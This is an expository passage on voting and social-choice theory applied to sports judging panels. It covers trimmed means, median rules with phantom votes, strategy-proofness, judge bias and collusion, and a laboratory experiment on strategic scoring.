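Organisers can get the score that strategic judges would produce under a trimmed mean by asking for sincere scores. On an odd panel, every strong equilibrium of a trimmed mean gives the median of the judges' ideal scores combined with a fixed list of phantom votes. Organisers can publish this list and take the median of the phantom votes and the judges' reported scores. This rule is the sincere equivalent of the trimmed mean, and it is strategy-proof by Moulin's theorem.

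### The same scores from sincere reports

On the running panel, whose ideal scores are .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, the Olympic mean gives .333 when judges are strategic. The equivalent rule that Louis and colleagues found, with phantoms at 0, .333, .667 and 1, gives the same score when judges are sincere. The plain average's equivalent, with phantoms at .20, .40, .60 and .80, gives .40 with sincere judges, the same score the plain average gives with strategic ones.

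Under the sincere equivalents, the judges would report their real ideals instead of splitting into two camps at the ends of the scale. The result also no longer depends on what the judges know about one another. With ideal scores of .05, .15, .25, .35 and .45, the plain average gives .35 if the judges know one another's ideals, but .05 if each believes the others' ideals could be anywhere. Its sincere equivalent gives .35 in both cases.

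The two rules give the same score only if the judges would otherwise have been strategic. For a running panel that would have scored sincerely anyway, the Olympic mean gives .35 and its equivalent gives .333.

Yamamura and Kawasaki showed that a wide range of rules, including the plain average, have equivalents of this kind. *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) gives a general method for any rule that treats judges alike, can produce every score on the scale, changes without jumps as reports change, and never lowers the score when a judge raises a report. As with trimming, the phantoms are the scores that result when some judges report 1 and the rest report 0. For example, if a federation used the halfway point between the median and the plain average, a panel of five would have phantoms at .10, .20, .80 and .90.

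For Yamamura, the good news in this theorem is that strategic judges reach a reasonable result even under a badly designed rule. The bad news is that organisers can't get a different result, such as the average of the judges' true ideals, because "we cannot escape from generalized median voter rules". Yamamura later extended the theorem to mechanisms in which judges submit something other than a score. If such a mechanism has a strong equilibrium and lets judges make moderate changes as well as radical ones, the outcome is again a median with phantoms, although the phantoms may then depend on who the judges are.

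Sincere equivalents can still have unwanted Nash equilibria. For example, five reports of .95 are an equilibrium under the median and the Olympic mean's equivalent, as are five reports of .80 under the plain average's equivalent. The organisers can remove these equilibria by giving every report a small effect on the score, for example by making the final score 90 per cent of the median plus 10 per cent of the plain average. Judge 5 can then lower a unanimous .95 to .931 by reporting 0, so five reports of .95 are no longer an equilibrium. The phantoms are .02, .04, .96 and .98, so the only equilibrium score on the running panel is .25, the median ideal. A unanimous panel still gets the score it reports, which was not true of the rescaled averages that Yamamura and Kawasaki proposed. The drawback is that sincere reporting is no longer always a judge's best choice, and the equilibrium reports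 are 0, 0, .228, 1 and 1.

Choosing how much to trim now amounts to choosing where the phantoms stand. For seven judges, the options are:

| Reports dropped at each end | Phantoms |
|---|---|
| 0 | .14, .29, .43, .57, .71, .86 |
| 1 | 0, .20, .40, .60, .80, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, .33, .67, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

A phantom at 0 and a phantom at 1 cancel out, so seven strategic judges under the Olympic mean are left with the same phantoms as five under the plain average.

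Organisers who use phantoms directly have far more rules to choose from. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, note that choosing an efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule means choosing n − 1 constants. On the halfpipe scale of 0 to 100, a panel of five has 4,598,126 such rules, and the three degrees of trimming correspond to only three of them, apart from rounding.

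### Phantoms as majority requirements

Judges may find it strange that four phantom scores count alongside their own. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) shows that a sequence of votes gives the same result. The chair starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up, asking the judges at each score whether to stop there. The number of votes needed to stop falls by one at each phantom score.

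Under the plain average's equivalent, a panel of five needs five votes to stop at a score below .20, four from .20, three from .40, two from .60 and one from .80. In the running example, three judges want to stop once the score reaches .25, but stopping there takes four votes. The panel stops at .40, where three votes are enough. Under the Olympic mean's equivalent, the requirement drops from four votes to three at .333, so the panel stops there. The median requires three votes at every score, so the panel stops at .25.

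A sincere judge votes to go on until the score reaches his or her ideal, and votes to stop from then on. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no judge can do better than this, as long as the others never switch back to "go on" after voting to stop.

Some legislatures already set stricter voting requirements for larger changes. Gershkov and colleagues cite Nebraska, where the legislature needs only a simple majority to raise property taxes in line with consumer prices. Larger increases of up to 5 per cent need three quarters of the votes, and anything above that needs a referendum.

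### What counts as the best score

Efficiency in Moulin's sense does not help the organisers choose a rule, because every score from .05 to .85 is efficient on the running panel. They need a measure of how well a score suits the panel as a whole.

If the goal is the smallest total distance between the final score and the judges' ideals, the best score is the median ideal, .25. Raising the score by .01 would bring it closer to two judges' ideals and take it further from three. If the goal is the smallest total squared distance, the best score is the average ideal, .39, because squaring gives large distances more weight. If only the largest distance matters, the best score is .45, halfway between the lowest and highest ideals.

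With strategic judges, the running panel does as follows on the three measures:

| Rule | Final score | Average distance | Average squared distance | Furthest judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .40 | .290 | .0945 | .45 |
| Olympic mean | .333 | .277 | .0976 | .517 |
| Median | .25 | .260 | .114 | .60 |

In the 2023 version of their work, Louis and colleagues report that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the minimum payoff, which they describe as a gain in efficiency and a loss in equality. The table shows the same pattern if a judge's payoff falls by one point for each point of distance.

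The gain in average payoff holds for every odd panel. With strategic judges, more trimming never moves the score away from the median ideal, and the total distance between the score and the judges' ideals falls steadily as the score approaches that median.

The loss for the worst-off judge is less general. When one judge wants 0 and another wants 1, the best score for the worst-off judge is .50, and trimming either moves the result away from .50 or leaves it unchanged. But on the panel that agrees a run was very good, with ideal scores of .80, .85, .88, .90 and .95, trimming also helps the worst-off judge. The furthest judge is .15 from the strategic score under the plain average, .10 under the Olympic mean and .08 under the median. Efficiency and equality conflict mainly when the judges disagree across the whole scale, which is common in politics and rare on a competent scoring panel.

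Organisers who still want to protect the worst-off judge can compare how far each rule can leave a judge from the result. On a panel of five, the plain average never leaves a judge more than .80 away, because a judge who is alone in wanting 1 can still raise the score to .20. The Olympic mean and the median can leave that judge a full 1.00 away. Putting all four phantoms at .50 keeps every judge within .50 of the result, and no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum distance, since one judge may want 0 and another 1. However, the judge this rule protects may be one of Galton's cranks.

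### When a minority gains from the average

Renault and Trannoy focus more on groups than on single judges. In one of their examples, a society has to divide school funds between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and each community cares only about its own. Majority voting gives all the money to the larger community, although both pay taxes. Under the plain average, a community with 40 per cent of the votes gets 40 per cent of the money.

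They define a minority as a group of voters whose ideals are the most extreme on one side of the overall median. For a minority that wants a higher result, switching from the median to the average protects the group if it raises the result, but not past the group's own median ideal. The group's median member needs to gain because a minority may decide whether to secede by a majority vote among its members.

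With equal weights, they show that a minority is certain to gain in this sense if

overall median ideal < minority's share of the panel < minority's median ideal.

Judges 4 and 5 make up 40 per cent of the running panel, a share that lies between the overall median of .25 and their ideals of .65 and .85. They gain from switching from the median to the average, which raises the final score from .25 to .40. Having a share in this range is sufficient for a group to gain from the switch, but not necessary. Judge 5 alone is only 20 per cent of the panel, which is below .25, but still gains because Judge 4 also reports 1.

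A trimmed mean drops t of the minority's reports and t of the other side's, so the minority's share has to be calculated from the reports that remain. Two judges out of seven have a 29 per cent share under the plain average, 20 per cent under the Olympic mean and none when the rule drops two reports at each end.

The average doesn't protect every minority. In the panel that agrees on a very good run, the judges at .90 and .95 are also 40 per cent of the panel, but the median is .88. Switching to the average lowers the result to .80, which is worse for both of them. With equal weights, the average moves the score towards the middle of the scale, so it helps only judges who want the score to move that way.

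The average can also move the score too far. Suppose four of seven judges want 0 and the others want .05, .06 and .90. The median is 0. Under the average, the judge at .90 reports 1, the others report 0, and the score is .143. That is worse than 0 for the judges at .05 and .06, who make up most of the minority. Renault and Trannoy suggest capping the reports, as Spain and Italy do when they limit the share of income tax that a taxpayer can direct to the church. With a cap of .40, the judge at .90 reports .40, the judge at .06 reports .02, and the score is .06, the minority's median ideal. Renault and Trannoy accept that a cap has an ethical drawback, because it rules out higher scores even if everybody wants them.

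When a minority is too small to gain from the average, a minimum report, or floor, can help. Renault and Trannoy prove that the average needs a lower floor than the median does. On the panel for the very good run, a floor has to exceed .88 to raise the score under the median, but only .80 under the average. With a floor of .82, the strategic average is .892. This remedy is only theoretical for a scoring panel, because the same floor would force the judges to give at least .82 to a skier who fell.

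### How far the result can stray from the average ideal

If organisers care about squared distance, they want the score that sincere judges would produce under the plain average. The median misses it because it ignores how far away the other judges' ideals are, and the plain average misses it when strategic judges exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy compared how large these two errors can be on a very large panel when the organisers know only the average ideal, m.

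The share of judges who want more than x, 1 − F(x), falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the area under this curve is m. At the strategic average y, the share who want more is equal to y. To the left of y the curve is at least as high as y, so m is at least y², and y is at most √m. The curve is also never above 1 to the left of y and never above y to the right, so m is at most y + (1 − y)y, which means y is at least 1 − √(1 − m).

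At the median, the share who want more is one half. The same argument puts the median between 2m − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) and 2m (or 1 if that is more than 1). It also works for a trimmed mean that drops a share a of the reports at each end, if we use a + (1 − 2a)y as the share who want more. The possible strategic scores are then:

| Rule | Average ideal .10 | Average ideal .25 | Average ideal .50 |
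|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .05 to .32 | .13 to .50 | .29 to .71 |
| 10% dropped at each end | 0 to .30 | .09 to .50 | .27 to .73 |
| 25% dropped at each end | 0 to .26 | 0 to .50 | .22 to .78 |
| Median | 0 to .20 | 0 to .50 | 0 to 1 |

When the average ideal is .50, the plain average is the safest choice. The median can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, because slightly more than half of the judges may want 1 while the rest want 0. Renault and Trannoy show that the plain average's range of possible results lies inside the median's whenever the average ideal is between .25 and .75. Outside these limits, neither range contains the other. For an average ideal of .90, which is realistic for a good halfpipe run, the plain average can range from .68 to .95 and the median from .80 to 1.

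A narrower range doesn't guarantee a smaller error on a particular panel. In Renault and Trannoy's counter-example, 40 per cent of the judges want exactly .40, and the ideals of the other 60 per cent spread evenly between 0 and .40. The ideals average .28, inside the zone where the average looks safer. But the strategic average is .40 and the median is .33. The judges below .40 have little room to exaggerate downwards, while those at .40 can report up to 1 to get exactly what they want. Dropping a quarter of the reports at each end gives .375, between the other two.

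Renault and Trannoy conclude that the ranges are useful to organisers who know little about how opinions vary. More generally, they argue that economists should compare the results rules produce when people are strategic, rather than reject every rule that is not strategy-proof.

### Two ways to balance opposing opinions

The average also has a justification that doesn't depend on measuring distances. Renault and Trannoy propose that if one judge's ideal rises and another's falls by the same amount, the panel's choice should not change. They call this cancellation of opposite changes. When judges have equal weights, the average of the ideals is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and the requirement that a unanimous panel gets what it wants.

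The running panel shows why. First, Judge 1's score rises from .05 to .39 and Judge 5's falls from .85 to .51. Then Judge 2's rises from .15 to .39 and Judge 4's falls from .65 to .41. Next, Judge 3's rises by .12 to .37 and Judge 5's falls by .12 to .39. Finally, Judge 3's rises by .02 and Judge 4's falls by .02, so all five scores are .39. Each step leaves the result unchanged, and a unanimous panel at .39 gets .39, so the original panel must also have got .39.

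The median satisfies a rival principle, which Ching used in 1995 to characterise it. The result should stay the same if two judges join the panel, one wanting 0 and the other 1. Adding them to the running panel leaves the median at .25 but raises the average from .39 to .421. Renault and Trannoy point out that no rule that respects unanimity can satisfy both principles.

A trimmed mean with a fixed trimming degree satisfies neither of them. Adding the two extreme judges raises the sincere Olympic mean of the running panel from .35 to .39. If instead Judge 5's ideal rises by .10 and Judge 4's falls by .10, the mean drops from .35 to .317. There are good statistical arguments for trimming, but as a principle for balancing opinions it is a compromise between two incompatible ideas.

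The choice of principle matters less than it seems, because both principles concern the judges' true ideals. Renault and Trannoy note that no game can always produce the average of the ideals in Nash equilibrium, since this average violates a condition found by Eric Maskin. The condition requires a winning score to keep winning if preferences change but no judge's opinion of it worsens relative to any other score. Suppose the average ideal is .39, and Judge 5's ideal then rises from .85 to .95. If judges prefer scores closer to their ideals, Judge 5 still prefers every score above .39 to .39, and .39 to every score below it. So .39 should still win, but the average ideal is now .41.

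### The best strategy-proof rule

If the average ideal is out of reach, a panel can still use a strategy-proof rule that comes close to it. Gershkov and colleagues look for the anonymous, strategy-proof rule that gives judges the highest total satisfaction on average, before anyone knows their ideals. Suppose satisfaction falls with the squared distance between the score and a judge's ideal, and the ideals are independent draws from a known distribution. Then the panel should move up the scale and stop at a score when the number of judges willing to stop there suggests that the average ideal is no higher.

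Suppose that every ideal from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that three of five judges are willing to stop at .40. On average, those three have an ideal of .20 and the other two an ideal of .70. The expected average of all five is .40, so the rule should require three votes to stop there. The same calculation gives four votes at .20, two at .60 and one at .80. These requirements correspond to phantoms at .20, .40, .60 and .80, so in this case the best strategy-proof rule is the sincere equivalent of the plain average.

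The figures below are the expected squared distance between the final score and a judge's ideal, for five judges who do not know one another's ideals:

| Rule | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| Average of the true ideals (unattainable) | .0667 |
| Plain average, strategic reports between .22 and .78 | .0700 |
| Sincere equivalent of the plain average | .0706 |
| Sincere equivalent of the Olympic mean | .0715 |
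| Median | .0762 |
| Plain average, strategic reports between 0 and 1 | .0773 |

The sincere equivalent does almost as well as the average does under Rosar's best restriction on reports. It also doesn't need the judges to have correct beliefs about their colleagues, and a unanimous panel can still award .95.

This ranking depends on ideals being spread evenly over the whole scale. If the organisers knew that every ideal would fall between .80 and .90, with all values equally likely, the best phantoms would be .82, .84, .86 and .88. With phantoms at .20, .40, .60 and .80, the panel's score would then always be its lowest ideal.

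On a large panel, one fixed majority requirement is enough. Gershkov and colleagues show that it should equal the expected share of judges whose ideals lie below the average ideal. With the density 2(1 − y), the average ideal is .333, and five ninths of the judges want less than that. The 56th lowest of 100 sincere reports is therefore close to .333, while the median is about .293 and the plain average with strategic judges is .382. In their application to politics, voters' incomes determine what they want, and the best requirement at the United States' level of income inequality is a two-thirds majority.

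A fixed requirement no longer works in general when ideals depend on a shared circumstance that the organisers can't observe in advance. Scoring panels are an example, because the judges' ideals depend on how good the run is. Suppose a run's worth could be anywhere on the scale, and each judge's ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere within .02 of it. If three of five judges are willing to stop at a given score, the average ideal is probably a little below that score. If only two are willing, it is probably a little above. Three votes is then the right requirement except close to the ends of the scale, and the best strategy-proof rule is almost exactly the ordinary median.

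## Biased judges, honest assessments and reputation

The ordinary median does well when the judges' ideal scores lie close to what the run is worth. A strategy-proof rule gives judges no reason to hide their ideal scores, but the ideal score of a judge with a favourite may be far from that judge's honest assessment of the performance.

Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge: Don't Vote!*, point out that the grade a judge wants a competitor to receive, the grade the judge thinks the competitor merits, and the grade the judge gives can all differ. Strategy-proofness makes the grade given match the grade wanted, but neither has to match the grade the judge thinks is merited. They also write that under their version of the median "honesty is the best policy", but this is true only if a judge wants competitors to get the grades the judge thinks they merit.

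### A judge who wants the highest possible score

Suppose four judges give a run 80, 82, 84 and 86. The fifth honestly thinks it deserves 83, but the skater is a compatriot and the judge wants the final score to be as high as possible. The judge's ideal score is therefore 100, and a report of 100 is sincere, although it is 17 points above the honest assessment. If the judge reports 83, all three rules give 83. If the judge reports 100, the results are these:

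| Rule | Final score | Gain | Lowest report that earns the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.4 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Olympic mean | 84 | 1 | 86 |
| Median | 84 | 1 | 84 |

Under the average, each extra point this judge reports adds a fifth of a point to the final score, up to 100. Under the Olympic mean, each extra point adds a third of a point, but only up to 86. Under the median, it adds a whole point, but only up to 84. The median therefore doesn't remove the incentive to be dishonest. Reporting 84 instead of an honest 83 raises the final score by a point, though exaggerating further has no added effect.

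The gain is small because the other four judges nearly agree. If they had given 60, 70, 90 and 95, and the fifth judge's honest score were 75, reporting 100 instead would raise the average by 5 points, the Olympic mean by 6.7 and the median by 15. The median protects well against one biased judge only if the others' middle scores are close together.

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), Balinski and Laraki measure a rule's manipulability by adding, in the worst case, the number of judges who could raise the final score and the number who could lower it. With five judges, the total is 10 for the plain average and 6 for the median, which is the lowest possible. By the same count, the Olympic mean scores 8, because only the highest judge cannot raise the result and only the lowest cannot lower it. This measure helps work out how many judges would be worth bribing, but it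 ignores how far each could move the score.

No way of combining scores can extract an honest assessment from a judge who always wants 100, because that judge has the same incentives after a brilliant run as after a fall. Amoros (2022), in *Evaluation and strategic manipulation*, describes the general problem that nobody can verify experts' honest judgments, and those judgments do not entirely determine what the experts want.

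The organisers could leave out the compatriot's score. In the example, the other four scores give 83 under every rule, which is also the biased judge's honest assessment. The international ski federation, FIS, takes a milder approach in the halfpipe by requiring every judge on a panel to represent a different country, so a competitor can have at most one compatriot among the judges. Neither measure helps if a judge's favourite comes from another country.

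### Why real panels do not polarize

Basic theory predicts extreme reports even from unbiased judges who almost agree. Suppose five judges have ideal scores of .70, .72, .75, .78 and .80 and know one another's ideals. Sincere reports would give .75 under all three rules. But under the plain average, the equilibrium reports are 0, .6, 1, 1 and 1, and the final score is .72. The judge at .72 reports .6 because that brings the average to exactly .72. Under the Olympic mean the final score is also .72, but the same judge has to report .16 to reach it.

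Real judges' scores don't show this much exaggeration. Krumer and colleagues found that halfpipe judges' scores for the same run differ by an average of 2.40 points out of 100. In theory, judges who don't know one another's ideal scores exaggerate less when they expect the panel to roughly agree, but on a panel of five they should still exaggerate about fivefold.

A simpler explanation is that judges dislike giving scores they don't believe in. Balinski and Laraki include a wish to grade honestly among the things a judge might care about, alongside the final score. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model of costly misreporting measures dishonesty by the distance between the report and the ideal score. For a biased judge, it makes more sense to measure it from the honest assessment q. Suppose, then, that the judge minimises

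½ (y − p)² + ½ c (s − q)²,

where y is the final score, p is the ideal score, s is the report, and c is the weight the judge puts on honesty. Under the plain average, the best report is

s = q + (p − y)/(cn).

Under a trimmed mean, n − 2t replaces n in the formula, but only inside the range where the report affects the result. Exaggerating beyond that range brings the judge a penalty and no benefit, so the judge stops at the edge. The formula is an illustration, not an estimate of how real judges behave.

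For unbiased judges, q and p are the same. If c = 1, the near-consensus panel has these equilibrium reports:

| Rule | Reports | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .69, .714, .75, .786, .81 | .75 |
| Olympic mean | .70, .71, .75, .79, .80 | .75 |

Even a moderate dislike of dishonesty removes the polarization. Trimming makes the judges at .70 and .80 completely honest, because the rule drops their reports and exaggerating would gain them nothing. But the judges at .72 and .78 exaggerate slightly more than under the plain average, because each of their reports now has a weight of a third instead of a fifth.

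The biased judge who honestly thinks 83 and wants 100 faces the same two effects. The table gives this judge's best report when the other four scores are 80, 82, 84 and 86, with the final score in brackets:

| Weight on honesty (c) | Plain average | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 100 (86.4) | 86 (84) | 84 (84) |
| 1 | 86.3 (83.7) | 86 (84) | 84 (84) |
| 5 | 83.7 (83.1) | 84.1 (83.4) | 84 (84) |

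If the judge cares little about honesty, trimming works as organisers hope and cuts the exaggeration from 17 points to 3. But a judge who cares a lot exaggerates more under the Olympic mean than under the plain average, and the final score is further from 83. A small exaggeration is hardly worthwhile for this judge under the plain average, but trimming increases its benefit.

The judge in this example knows the other scores. Most judges don't, so they can't be sure their reports will count. Suppose a judge's honest score is equally likely to have any rank among the n scores. It counts with probability (n − 2t)/n and has weight 1/(n − 2t) if it counts, so its expected weight is 1/n for any amount of trimming. A small exaggeration therefore moves the final score by the same amount on average under all three rules. A large one is less effective under trimming because it makes the report more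 likely to be dropped.

When halfpipe panels switched to trimming, they also grew from five judges to six. By this reasoning, small exaggerations should have shrunk by about a sixth, entirely because of the extra judge. The favouritism Krumer and colleagues measured was already small and appears to have fallen by more than that, although the estimate is imprecise. Trimming may also have increased c, the weight judges put on honesty, by making biased scores more embarrassing.

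### Reputation and outlying scores

Halfpipe score sheets identify the judges and strike out the dropped scores, so anyone can see whose score did not count. Krumer and colleagues describe a trade-off between a judge's private wish to help a favourite and the wish to look unbiased. Giving the highest score helps the favourite most, even though the rule drops it, but a judge who wants to look fair would prefer to give a score that counts.

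In the example with scores of 80, 82, 84 and 86, a biased judge who reports 86 raises the Olympic mean by a full point, but the report ties for the highest score and so has an even chance of being struck out. A report of 85 still raises the mean by two thirds of a point and always counts.

One struck-out score is weak evidence of bias. A panel of six always loses two scores, so even a perfectly fair judge should expect to have one in three struck out. A long record of high scores for compatriots is stronger evidence. Since the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert has warned the head judge when scores are very far apart, but the spread of scores within runs did not shrink after it was introduced. FIS has no direct sanctions for outlying scores, though Krumer and colleagues think that judges who often give them could damage their careers.

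In *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (2004), the economist Jungmin Lee models figure skating judges who avoid outlying scores because the organisers later assess them on how closely they matched the rest of the panel. *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (Lee, 2008) tests the idea on scores from the World Championships between 2001 and 2003, and finds that judges adjust their scores to reach a target level of agreement with the others. The working-paper version adds a natural experiment, in which the spread of scores depended on how the organisers assessed the judges.

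This is good evidence that judges respond to incentives other than the final score, which the basic theory leaves out. It also means, as Lee concludes, that agreement among judges does not prove accuracy. Since nobody can observe an honest assessment, organisers compare each judge with the rest of the panel. This penalises any unusual score, whether it comes from a biased judge or from one who noticed something the others missed.

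Suppose three of five judges see a fault and think the run deserves 73, while the other two miss it and give 83. Each of the three believes the rest of the panel will give 83. If they dislike standing out as much as they dislike dishonesty, and ignore their effect on the final score, they report 78, halfway between 73 and 83. The median is then 78 instead of 73, and the average is 80 instead of 77. A minority of outlying scores has little effect on the median, but here the median fails to reflect the majority's opinion because each member of the majority expected to be an outlier.

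The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion matters to the judge. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites earlier research that found that national skating federations tended to choose judges who had shown the most national bias. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and preferred those who had shown the least. Wanting to keep judging thus gave skating judges a reason to exaggerate more and ski jumping judges a reason to exaggerate less.

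After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which score. It argued that judges could then secretly break any deal they had made. But anonymity also protects biased judges from the press and the public, and Zitzewitz found no sign that the advantage skaters get from having a compatriot on the panel shrank afterwards.

### Judges who care about the ranking

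Most panels score several competitors, and a judge may care more about who wins than about any particular score. Suppose the compatriot's scores from the other judges are again 80, 82, 84 and 86, and a rival's are 81, 83, 85 and 87. The fifth judge honestly thinks the compatriot deserves 83 and the rival 84. With honest reports, the rival wins by a point under all three rules. If judges must give whole numbers, these are the smallest changes that reverse the order:

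| Rule | Report for the compatriot | Report for the rival | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86 | 81 | 83.6 and 83.4 |
| Olympic mean | 85 | 82 | 83.7 and 83.3 |
| Median | 84 | 83 | 84 and 83 |

The median is the easiest of the three to manipulate here, because this judge's honest scores happen to be the median for both skaters. No one looking at the score sheet would find the reported scores of 84 and 83 suspicious.

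Balinski and Laraki distinguish between grading and ranking for this reason. A rule is strategy-proof in grading if a judge whose grade is above the final grade can move the final grade only down by changing the report, and a judge whose grade is below can move it only up. They prove that only rules that pick a fixed position in the order of grades, such as the median or the second highest, meet this condition. This family is narrower than Moulin's because they also require the final grade to rise whenever every judge's grade rises. A phantom vote at 50 can violate this requirement by keeping the final grade at 50.

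Suppose a judge grades A above B, but the panel puts B above A. A rule is strategy-proof in ranking if such a judge can neither raise A's final grade nor lower B's. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule achieves this. The fixed-position rules are the only ones under which a judge who can do one of these things cannot do the other.

If a judge grades A above B but B has the higher median, the judge can't both raise A's median and lower B's. A judge can raise A's median only if their grade for A is no higher than that median. Their grade for B is lower still, so it is already below B's median, and lowering it further changes nothing. Likewise, a judge who can lower B's median has already graded A above A's median, so raising that grade changes nothing. Under the plain average, a judge can nearly always raise A's score and lower B's.

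This guarantee covers only judges who think the panel has the order wrong. The judge in the example agreed that the rival was better, and so could move both medians. The guarantee is therefore less useful against national bias than against honest disagreement.

### A skating competition under two rules

Balinski and Laraki compared the rules on real scores from the men's short program at the 2001 Four Continents figure skating championships. Nine judges marked each skater on a scale up to 12. The official rule used these marks only to rank the skaters for each judge, but Balinski and Laraki asked what would have happened if the marks had decided the result directly. They assumed that the marks were honest and that the judges cared only about the final order of the six leading skaters.

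Under the plain average, any of the nine judges acting alone could have produced exactly the order he or she preferred. One judge could have done it without changing any mark by more than .7. This was easy partly because the averages of the skaters in third to sixth place ranged only from 10.64 to 10.81.

Balinski and Laraki's method, majority judgment, ranks competitors by their median grades, using the lower of the two middle grades when the number of grades is even. If two competitors have the same median, the method removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the medians of the remaining grades. Three of the skaters had a median of 10.8, so this tie-break decided their places.

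Under majority judgment, no judge could have changed the first two places. Two judges could have changed nothing, and four could only have swapped two neighbouring skaters. One could still have achieved exactly the order he or she wanted, and the remaining two could have moved a skater from sixth place to fourth or third. The first judge, for instance, wanted to swap the skaters in second and third place, but had already marked the second-placed skater below that skater's median and the third-placed skater above that skater's median.

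The comparison strongly favours the median, but it assumes each judge knows exactly what marks the other eight will give. A judge would know much less before marking the first skater. Balinski and Laraki point out that judges learn more as the competition goes on, because officials announce the results after every performance. The last skaters' scores are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

### What the median loses in a ranking

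Ranking by medians can go against the preferences of most of the panel. In one of Balinski and Laraki's examples, reduced here to five judges and a scale of 0 to 20, the grades are:

| Competitor | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Four of the five judges give B the higher grade, but A wins on the median. The average would choose B, with 11.2 to A's 8.8. Balinski and Laraki consider the example very artificial, and argue that the majority's opinion of each competitor matters more than which of the two it prefers. But if the judges care only about the order, any one of the four who prefer B can overturn A's win alone. Judges 1 and 2 can each pull A's median below 8 by giving A less than 8, and Judges 4 and 5 can each lift B's median above 12 by giving B more than 12.

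A second weakness is that an extra judge can harm the competitor they prefer. Suppose seven judges give A a median of 15 and B a median of 14, and an eighth then gives A 6 and B 4. Both medians fall, and B can overtake A, depending on the grades just below the medians. Balinski and Laraki reply that this cannot happen on a small jury, because every member must take part. That is a fair reply for a fixed panel, but organisers who add or remove a judge could still change the winner.

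Ranking rules that use only each judge's order of the competitors have worse problems. At the 1997 European figure skating championships, one skater placed sixth, but his performance swapped the skaters in second and third, who had already competed. This can't happen under the trimmed mean, median or plain average, because each competitor's final score depends only on his or her own marks. A strategic judge could still bring the problem back by marking later skaters with the earlier results in mind.

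### Deals between judges

Judges can also trade favours across competitions. If judges care only about one final score and have single-peaked preferences over it, no group can gain by misreporting together under the median. But a judge who cares little about one event may help a colleague there in return for help in another. At the 2002 Olympics, a French judge said her federation had pressed her to support a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, though she later withdrew the statement.

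Figure skating at that time ranked skaters by majority rule, so the support of five of the nine judges was enough to win. Zitzewitz notes that ranking by the median protects well against a minority of judges but may encourage a majority to collude. Suppose that a bloc on a panel of nine reports 100 and every other judge gives an honest 83:

| Size of the bloc | Plain average | Olympic mean | Median |
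|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 83 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 83 |
| 5 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 100 |

Under the median, a bloc has no effect on the result until it gains a fifth member, who gives it full control. A judge who wants to fix a result therefore has a strong reason to approach four colleagues but little reason to approach only one.

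## Laboratory experiments and evidence from real panels

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter can choose each judge's ideal score. If a student earns more money the closer the group's result is to 35, then 35 is that student's ideal score, and the experimenter knows the exact size of any misreport. On a real panel, researchers can't see the judges' ideal scores, so they have to infer bias from patterns in the reports.

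### Choosing a number in groups of five

Louis and colleagues tested their theorems on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. They held nine sessions of 15 students, three under the plain average, three under the Olympic mean and three under the median. Each session lasted 80 rounds, except for one median session that a technical fault cut to 76. In each round the students formed new groups of five at random, and each group had to choose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every member had a different ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the group's result.

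The students could see all five ideal numbers, the others' votes as they came in, and the result and payoffs those votes would produce. The round ended at a random time between 21 and 25 seconds after it began, which made it hard to wait until the last moment to change a vote. This is close to the situation the theory describes, in which judges know one another's ideal scores and can revise their reports until nobody wants to change. The setup also let students find a good vote without any theory, by trying votes and watching the result change.

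Louis and colleagues drew the ideal numbers only partly at random, choosing 240 sets for which at least two of the rules should give different results. Sets with a middle ideal close to 50 would have been little use for comparing the rules, because all three then have nearly the same equilibrium result. The researchers used the same sets in the same order under every rule, which makes the comparison fair. However, because of how they chose the sets, the differences between the rules are larger than they would be for a typical panel.

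The table gives the average distance, in points, between the groups' results and five benchmarks:

| Distance of the result from | Plain average | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median ideal | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| The centre of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| The strong-equilibrium result | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| The result of sincere votes | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| The average ideal | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |

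More trimming moved the results towards the median ideal and away from the centre of the scale, as the theorems predict for strategic voters. The differences between the rules on both measures were statistically significant. Under the plain average and the Olympic mean, the results were closer to the strong equilibrium than to the result of sincere votes. Louis and colleagues estimated that these results behaved like a weighted average of the two predictions, with 77 per cent of the weight on the equilibrium and 23 per cent on sincere voting.

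The last row matters to organisers who want the average of the true ideals. Groups came almost equally close to it with or without dropping one vote at each end, but under the median they missed it by about three points more. The median would probably do less badly on ordinary panels, because Louis and colleagues deliberately included many groups whose middle ideal was far from the centre.

### How far the votes were from the ideals

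Organisers usually trim because they hope that judges will then report more sincerely. The experiment gave this hope only weak support. The next table shows the average distance between a student's vote and that student's own ideal:

| Student's position in the group | Plain average | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| Middle ideal | 16.98 | 14.27 | 2.78 |
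| Second or fourth ideal | 22.49 | 23.57 | 10.40 |
| Lowest or highest ideal | 18.68 | 16.79 | 18.60 |

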